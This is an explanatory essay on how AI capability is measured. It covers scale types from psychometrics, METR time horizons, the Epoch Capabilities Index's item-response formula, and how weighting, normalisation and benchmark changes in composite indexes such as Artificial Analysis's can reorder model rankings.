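# Natural-unit metrics and composite benchmark scores as measures of AI capability

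## Measurement scales and what a natural unit is

Researchers track the capability of AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so charting several years of progress requires a common scale. One option is a composite score, which combines results from several benchmarks into a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI launched its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with nearly 40 benchmarks, and the index's points have no meaning outside it. The other option is a natural unit, which people define independently of the test and the models being tested. Examples are an hour, a dollar, a bit and a token (the chunk of text that a language model reads and writes). The best-known natural-unit metric is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to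 Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The two scales show different patterns of growth over the same years. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In the fourteen months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 18-fold, while Epoch's trend line rose by about 16 points from a starting value near 143. To compare the two metrics, Epoch AI took the logarithm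 of the time horizon, which puts it on an approximately linear scale, and left the ECI unchanged. The trends match only after one of the scales is transformed, and it is not obvious which scale measures capability in equal steps.

### Scales and the changes they allow

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether it is possible to measure human sensation, and its members ended as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the deadlock to the word "measurement" and proposed a practical test that sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve every purpose they served before.

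An ordinal scale records only order. The classic example is mineral hardness, which geologists rank from 1 (softest) to 10. Squaring every number would lose no information, because the minerals would stay in the same order. The same is true of any monotone transformation, meaning a change of scale that preserves the order of all values, even if it changes the gaps between them.

Temperature in Celsius has more structure. Converting it to Fahrenheit is an affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive constant (9/5) and adds another constant (32). Warming from 100 to 120 °C is twice as much warming as from 20 to 30 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the changes are 36 and 18 degrees. Celsius is an interval scale because the conversion preserves these ratios between differences. It does not preserve ratios between the temperatures themselves. An object at 60 °C is not twice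 as hot as one at 30 °C; the same temperatures are 140 and 86 in Fahrenheit, and about 333 and 303 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero.

Running speed is measured on a ratio scale. It has a true zero, and its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant, as when converting metres per second to kilometres per hour. A runner at 10 metres per second is therefore twice as fast as one at 5 metres per second, in any unit.

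Everyday claims about AI progress need different scales, and people rarely check which one they have.

| Scale | Changes it allows | Example | A claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any monotone transformation | Mineral hardness | Model B is more capable than model A |
| Interval | Affine transformations | Celsius temperature | Progress has sped up: B to C was a bigger step than A to B |
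| Ratio | Multiplication by a positive constant | Running speed, duration | C is twice as capable as B; capability grows by a fixed percentage a year |

The type of scale also limits what arithmetic can be done with the scores. Stevens noted that the median case stays the median under any monotone transformation, but a case at the mean is sure to stay there only under an affine one. A mean computed on an ordinal scale is therefore wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. Stevens did not want to ban such means, because they often give useful results in practice, but he advised caution about the conclusions drawn from them.

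Hours, tokens, bits and dollars are all measured on ratio scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens later reserved the term "natural unit" for scales that allow no transformation of their numbers, such as counts of objects. A count of tokens meets this stricter definition, but a time in hours does not, because it can be converted to minutes. For AI metrics, the useful sense is a looser one, in which a unit's size is fixed independently of any benchmark, as a clock fixes the length of an hour.

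### Log-odds, the logistic curve and three models

A benchmark score is itself on a ratio scale, so long as nobody takes it for more than a share of questions. A model with 40% has twice as many right answers as a model with 20%. The trouble starts when someone reads the score as an amount of ability. Test theorists usually make that move by way of log-odds. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and

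log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has 1, an 88% chance has 2 and a 95% chance has 3. Chances below 50% have negative log-odds. Each added unit multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72. Solving the formula for *p* gives the logistic curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* is the log-odds. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat towards 0 and 1, so one more unit of log-odds raises a model at 50% by 23 percentage points but a model at 88% by only 7.

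Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, use this curve to estimate latent ability, which they can't observe and instead use a statistical model to infer from patterns of success and failure. In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, *x* is the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. The assumed curve that converts this difference into a probability is called the link function. The logistic curve is the conventional choice, but other S-shaped curves often fit test data about as well.

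Suppose now that three successive models score 20%, 40% and 60% on some benchmark.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Model C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 2^(score/10) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 12 | 48 |

Progress is steady in the top row, slows in the middle row and accelerates in the bottom row, but the order of the models is the same in all three. Other formulas could produce other patterns, because for any three ordered scores some monotone transformation gives the two steps between them any chosen positive sizes. The values in the bottom row quadruple at each step, so their logarithms rise in a straight line, as in the time-horizon chart.

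Gaps between scores are least trustworthy near the ends of a benchmark's range. MMLU is a 2020 test of knowledge in subjects from genetics to international law, on which random guessing earns 25%. Lee gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately earn is about 93%. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that leading models score too near the maximum to be told apart. The gains after GPT-4 are small because of this ceiling, and gaps of a point or two may be noise, in which case even the order of the models is uncertain. Converting scores to log-odds helps only partly. It makes a step from 90% to 95% count for almost as much as one from 40% to 60%, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key.

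A metric in natural units can still be imprecise when a model nears the limit of the test tasks. The hardest tasks in METR's suite in early 2026 took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### From reading to quantity, and from quantity to capability

Any capability metric requires two inferences, first from the reading, such as a list of tasks passed and failed, to the quantity measured, such as a time horizon in hours, and then from that quantity to capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that how tight the link in each inference must be depends on the claim. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, even if both links are fairly loose. Concluding that the first is 50% better would require both links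 to be close to laws of nature.

Lewis illustrates the gap with football. A stopwatch measures running speed on a ratio scale, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But speed correlates only loosely with how good a footballer someone is, and there is no instrument for measuring other ingredients, such as vision and ball control. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, yet career earnings and championships can separate the greatest players from the rest by orders of magnitude. Metres per second and dollars are both natural units, but they give very different gaps between the same two players.

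A natural unit therefore helps with the inference from reading to quantity, but not with the inference from quantity to capability. An hour is the same length in 2023 as in 2026, and the same for a weak model as for a strong one. That does not establish whether a model gains as much capability when its horizon goes from one hour to two as when it goes from ten to eleven. A reading can also be imprecise even when its unit is well defined, as with an estimate of 5 to 66 hours.

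Psychologists treat the inference from quantity to trait as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a number measures what people take it to measure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers to a questionnaire on English comprehension may fit Rasch's model well and give repeatable results, but it can still be unclear what the questionnaire measures. Researchers also have to check, for instance, whether other procedures meant to measure the same ability agree with it.

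### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

Psychologists have assigned numbers to ability for more than a century. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) that the field had never critically tested the hypothesis that some psychological attributes are quantities, although it depends on that hypothesis. He also argued that a loose definition of measurement hid this omission. That definition, which came from Stevens, was the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. It counts any consistent scoring rule as measurement, whether or not the attribute being scored is a quantity.

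Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, explains that a quantity needs more than ordered levels. Levels are ordered if, of any two different levels, one is greater, and if A is greater than C whenever A is greater than B and B is greater than C. The levels of a quantity must also add up, as lengths of 3 metres and 2 metres make a length of 5 metres. Nobody can yet explain what feature of a test question would make it require exactly twice the ability that another does. Michell quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson's admission that for latent attributes "there is no natural metric".

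In Rasch's model, all the information about distances comes from inconsistent answers. A test-taker whose ability is a little below a question's difficulty will sometimes get it right anyway, and how often this happens shows how far below they are. Michell points out that if testing conditions removed every source of noise, each person would pass all the questions up to some level and fail all the harder ones. The result would be a perfect ranking with no distances in it, so better observation would make the measurement worse. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and loses them when it clears, which raises the suspicion that the haze produced them.

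Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that Michell's charge applies to older test theory and is largely irrelevant to item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that modellers indirectly test the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative each time they check such a model against data. Michell answers that a good fit proves little when test-builders discard the questions that fit badly. Comparing a more able person on a harder question with a less able person on an easier one could settle the matter, because the order of abilities and difficulties alone does not predict who is more likely to answer correctly. Psychometricians have not worked out all the tests needed to do this.

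Michell is right on one mathematical point, whatever the merits of his wider charge. He rewrites Rasch's model by replacing each value *x* with *e*^*x*, so that success depends on the ratio of ability to difficulty instead of the difference between them. The predicted probabilities stay the same. A series of AI models that gained a constant amount per year on the original scale would grow exponentially on the rewritten one, and no pattern of right and wrong answers could be evidence for one description over the other.

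### How thermometry reached its scale

Temperature is a hopeful precedent for measuring AI capability. People could once tell hotter from colder but had no agreed way to compare the gaps, which is roughly where AI evaluation stands now. *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, is the standard account of how temperature measurement developed from there, and NYU's lecture notes on the book reproduce many of its figures. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers had calibrated them at the freezing and boiling points of water, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

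Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. An experimenter wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only a quantity Y, such as the height of a liquid. Inferring X from Y requires a law relating the two, and testing that law would require readings of X. Converting hours of human work into capability involves the same circularity.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid measured temperature most accurately. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and compared each thermometer's reading with the temperature he had calculated for the mixture. On a scale with boiling water at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. The results favored mercury, but the calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and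 John Dalton was among those who rejected that assumption.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test when made from different glass. At 350 °C on an air thermometer, mercury in one kind of crystal read 360.5 °C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. The test needed no theory of heat and ruled out mercury, a leading candidate, but it could not show that air expands evenly with temperature.

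Physicists needed thermodynamics to define a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Applying this definition to real instruments took further temperature measurements, so some circularity remained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang argues that the circularity did no harm because each standard was good enough to support the theory and experiments that later corrected it.

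AI metrics have further to go than thermometers did. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by a few degrees between shared fixed points, whereas the ECI and the time horizon are related by a logarithm and have hardly any fixed points in common. Lewis leaves open whether a theory will ever do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. Evaluators could apply Regnault's test without such a theory, by building two task suites to the same recipe and checking whether they give a model the same time horizon. METR's suite of early 2026 would probably have failed this test at the top of its range. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like 8 hours, or 20.

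## Averaging benchmark scores

The simplest composite score is a weighted average. Its maker chooses a set of benchmarks, converts each result to a common range, gives each benchmark a weight and adds up the weighted results. If *s* is a model's score on one benchmark, *f* is the score that will count as 0 and *h* is the score that will count as 1, the usual conversion is

normalised score = (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

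Averaging benchmark scores requires choosing the benchmarks, the weights and the two reference points *f* and *h*, and any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

One current index of this kind comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1, released in November 2026, averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

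| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
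| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics research problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and not guessing wrongly (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% |

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The average of these scores is 26.05, close to the published total of 26.0.

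Most of the components are percentages, but AA-Briefcase is scored with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Language models judge pairs of submissions, and the firm turns their verdicts into ratings. It then subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000, so that 500 counts as 0 and 2,500 as 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm had chosen a range of 1,000 points instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, just as it would if the weight were doubled. Elo ratings are a form of log-odds, so the index adds log-odds on one component to raw percentages on most of the others.

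A benchmark's influence on an average grows with both its stated weight and the spread of models' scores. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a range of 50% to 80% for frontier models on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 40% to 99% on HumanEval, a coding test. In an equally weighted average, HumanEval would have about twice the influence of GPQA.

When all scores are weighted equally, a subject's share of the average also depends on how many scores the designers divide it into. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, averages nine scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that seven of them are language tasks and two concern human behaviour, so language makes up 78% of the total. Equal weights could also be applied to the two groups, which would reduce language's share to 50%.

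### Changes of version

Benchmarks saturate, so index makers have to keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis replaced benchmarks in its index five times in 2026, not counting minor fixes.

| Version | Added or upgraded | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 (June) | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
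| 4.2 (September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 (September) | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 5.0 (October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |

Every component of the January version has since been changed or removed. GDPval-AA, which tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, had the largest weight in June, at 20% of the total (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but was no longer in the index by the end of October. Saturation was one reason for the changes. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) also wanted more tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. The firm had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but decided that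 frontier models were advancing too fast to wait for version 5.

These changes shift the same model's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points on version 4.1.1, released in August, and 51 on version 4.3 in September. The gaps between scores change too, which affects comparisons between models. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at different levels of reasoning effort grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download its parameters, grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters had been promised but not yet released; the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader. IT之家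 attributes the wider gap partly to private tests, which removed gains from training on public questions. That is plausible, but version 5 also changed the subjects and their weights, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much each change contributed.

Old models also drop out of the comparison unless someone runs them on the new tests. The website Globaia used the index for its chart of AI progress until November 2026, then switched to Epoch AI's ECI because version 5 of the index covered only the newest models. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an estimate from item response theory.

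### How rescaling reverses a ranking

The order of two models can depend on how scores are normalised, even when the tests, weights and answers stay the same. Suppose model X scores 40% and 80% on two equally weighted tests, and model Y scores 60% and 65%. Y has the higher average, 62.5% to 60%. If the second test consists of yes-or-no questions, random guessing earns 50%, and many evaluators would rescale the scores so that 50% becomes 0% and 100% stays the same. X's 80% becomes (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%, and Y's 65% becomes 30%. X then has the higher average, 50% to 45%.

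The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Solving for *k* gives the normalisation formula with *f* = 1/*n* and *h* = 1. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a leaderboard for Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses this floor for multiple-choice questions and a floor of zero for tests where models write their own answers. The assumption of random guessing is crude, though. A model that can rule out two of four options will get half of its guesses right instead of a quarter, so no single floor fits every model.

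Removing easy questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the Artificial Analysis index counts only 40, because seven frontier models solved the other 30 on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 20 of the harder problems scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. A model that solves those 30 and 30 of the harder problems scores 86% and 75%. The gap between the two models grows from 14 points to 25, as it would under a guessing correction with a floor of 43%. The component also keeps its 10% weight in the index, so each remaining problem counts for 1.75 times as much as it would in the full set. There are still good practical reasons to drop problems that no longer separate the leading models.

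### Geometric means and reference machines

Computer engineers ran into this problem when comparing the speed of machines. They timed several programs on each machine, divided the times by those of a reference machine, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that taking the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. The following invented example, in which lower numbers are better, shows why.

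| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 40 | 25 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, A as reference | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, B as reference | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, A as reference | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, B as reference | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Whichever machine is the reference looks faster when scores are averaged with the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean puts A ahead by 12% either way. Changing the reference machine divides every machine's geometric mean by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same.

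AI developers also scale scores against references, much as computer benchmarks use a reference machine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rescaling scores between a lower and an upper reference, and updating the upper one as stronger models appeared. It cautions that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

Geometric means would not solve this problem, because moving the lower reference changes the zero as well as the unit. The correction for yes-or-no questions changes both by subtracting 50 from each score on the second test and then doubling the result. Applying these steps separately to models X and Y shows which step affects each average.

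| Second test | Arithmetic mean, X | Arithmetic mean, Y | Geometric mean, X | Geometric mean, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 60 | **62.5** | 56.6 | **62.4** |
| Doubled (new unit) | **100** | 95 | 80 | **88.3** |
| Minus 50 (new zero) | 35 | **37.5** | **34.6** | 30 |
| Minus 50, then doubled | **50** | 45 | **49.0** | 42.4 |

The arithmetic mean puts the models in a different order when the unit changes, but not when the zero changes, because the subtraction lowers both models' means by the same amount. The geometric mean keeps the same order when the unit changes, because doubling multiplies both models' means by the same factor. Its order changes when the zero changes, because subtracting 50 removes 63% of X's score on the second test and 77% of Y's.

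This weakness does not matter on ratio scales such as seconds or dollars, where nobody disputes the zero. When a benchmark percentage is used to measure ability, its zero is open to dispute, and the geometric mean is only as reliable as the choice of zero. A model with a corrected score of zero on one test also has a geometric mean of zero, however well it does on the rest.

Quantities with a true zero and a common unit can also be added directly. In the example, machine B runs both programs in 45 seconds and machine A takes 50, so someone who runs each program once should prefer B, even though A has the better geometric mean. Someone who runs program 1 twice as often as program 2 should prefer A, which takes 60 seconds to B's 65. The sum is meaningful because the times share a natural unit, but we still have to choose how much each program counts. Indexes for particular professions require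 the same choice. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights capabilities by how often they appear in a field's real-world tasks. Weighting by the market value of the work would also be reasonable, and could produce a different ranking.

### How much the order depends on the method

Averages still have advantages. They are transparent and easy to compute, and adding a new model doesn't change existing scores as long as the tests and references stay fixed. Epoch AI, by contrast, refits its whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points.

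An average is also less noisy than a single test. If each of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index had an independent random error of 3 points, the weighted average would have an error of only about 1.1 points. The noise on single benchmarks can be large. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups models whose order can't be determined from the test results. Its leading group has 13 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and four of 81 models on the language section of LiveBench, which has 140 tasks. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the tests share, such as a tendency to reward models trained on similar questions.

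In practice, reasonable ways of combining scores often rank models in nearly the same order. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models on financial tasks by the mean of nine metrics. Using the median instead gave a rank correlation of 0.974 with the original order, where 1 means identical, and so did giving equal weight to the algorithmic metrics and those judged by a language model. *DashArena* (2026) compared eight models at building interactive dashboards, and three ways of combining the results gave the same order. Weighting topics equally swapped only one pair of models, whose scores were already too close to separate. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led all eight of Artificial Analysis's indexes for particular fields and skills, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The order below it varied considerably from field to field.

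If one model beats another on every test, no choice of positive weights or monotone transformation of the separate scores can reverse their order. The order can change only if each model does better on some tests, which is the case at the frontier. IT之家 reports that no model led all nine evaluations in version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three, GPT-6 Astra on two, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 53 points, with Fable ahead on AA-Briefcase and Astra ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moving weight from AA-Briefcase to Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have favoured Astra.

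Even within one benchmark, the order of models with similar scores can depend on the mix of questions. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed that mix according to which model families the questions favoured. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, the share of model pairs within 5 percentage points of each other that swapped places was 5 to 19 percentage points higher than after comparable random changes. A fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed almost no effect. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which reports both average ranks and average accuracy, cautions that the order of models also depends heavily on which datasets are included.

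One way to avoid disputes about units and zeros is to use only the models' ranks on each test. Stanford's HELM leaderboard originally used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Order-preserving changes to a test's scale don't affect the mean win rate, but changing which other models are compared can. X and Y each win one test, so they tie at 50%. Adding a model that scores 50% on both tests puts Y ahead by 75% to 50%. Adding one that scores 30% and 70% instead puts X ahead by the same margin. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), this dependence was one reason HELM Capabilities used mean scores in 2025.

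The switch to average scores makes rankings easier to game. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to bring a model to the top, assuming that training on a subject gives a perfect score there. The median model among the 22 they examined would need 16 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 44.5 under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the corresponding numbers were 13 and 22 tasks. A large gain on a few tests can raise an average substantially, whereas a win rate stops rising on a test once the model has beaten every other model.

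## Indexes built from a statistical model of ability

Averages and win rates require results for every AI model on every benchmark, so old models drop out when the benchmarks change. A statistical model of ability can handle missing results because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. An AI model from 2023 and one from 2026 can then share a scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

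The best-known index of this kind is the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) set out its method, using 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. METR's time horizon is now one of those benchmarks, so the ECI and the time horizon are no longer fully independent.

### The formula behind the ECI

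In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's latent ability, which becomes its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is its discrimination, or how steeply scores rise with ability. The link function σ is the logistic curve, so α_b(C_m − D_b) is the log-odds of the expected score. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

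Psychometricians know this formula as the two-parameter logistic model of item response theory. Rasch's model is the special case in which all the discriminations are equal. The ECI differs from most uses of the theory by treating a whole benchmark as a single question. Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The way designers divide up their tests therefore still affects the index, as it would a simple average. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit.

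Epoch AI illustrates discrimination with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (discrimination 0.08) | ARC-AGI (discrimination 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

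ARC-AGI separates models close to its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it covers a narrower range of ability. The same 60-point gain represents almost three times as large an increase in ability on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

### How overlapping results produce a scale

An invented example shows how the method links models that never took the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a discrimination of 1. Models A and B take an easy benchmark and score 50% and 88%. These are log-odds of 0 and 2, so B is 2 units more able than A. Models B and C take a hard benchmark and score 27% and 50%, or log-odds of −1 and 0, so C is 1 unit more able than B. C is therefore 3 units more able than A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for C on the easy benchmark and about 5% for A on the hard one.

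Scores from models that take both benchmarks show how the discriminations compare. If two other models are 1 unit of log-odds apart on the easy benchmark and 2 units apart on the hard one, the hard benchmark is twice as steep. The gap between B and C then shrinks to half a unit, and C is 2.5 units above A.

No set of values fits real scores perfectly, so Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the best overall fit. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and discrimination. For each model, Epoch publishes the mean of the plausible ability values with a 90% interval. The method treats scores as less noisy near the ends of a benchmark's range. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should miss by 6 points when it is 90%.

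Epoch AI also corrects the scores for random guessing and for known errors in the benchmarks before fitting. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 57% there counts as a perfect one. When a model has been tested at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses its best result on each benchmark. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates or computing power.

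The statistical model's predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or if you divide them all by some number and multiply every discrimination by that number. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit, as Celsius did for temperature. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

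Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's original score of 1.60 converts to 125 on the ECI scale. Epoch AI scored it at 126 in an early version of the index.

GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the scale's zero is arbitrary, so this does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. These two models anchor the scale, so their scores are fixed by definition and have no error bars. Any uncertainty about the gap between them appears in the scores of all the other models instead.

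### Strengths and weak joints

The main advantage of the ECI is that it remains useful after individual benchmarks in it stop being useful. The table below uses scores from the early version. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
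| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

No single test in the index could cover the whole period. When GPT-4 was released, GSM8K was nearly saturated, while the mock competition was still almost impossible for models. Combining these two tests with the other benchmarks in the index puts LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 on one scale, 54 points apart.

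Such a chain is weakest where a model scores close to 0% or 100%. In the table, GPT-4 links GSM8K to the mock competition, but its 1% score on the competition gives little information about how far its ability falls below that benchmark's difficulty. With a simple allowance for noise, a score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. New benchmarks are especially hard to place, because most models do badly on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

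Still, one number per model accounts for much of the variation in scores. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula fits the scores used to make the estimates, which is easier than predicting new ones.

The index also seems fairly robust to developers training for particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Estimated abilities were only 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the first group, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is some evidence against gross manipulation, but training for one test could still inflate the score of a model evaluated on only four or five.

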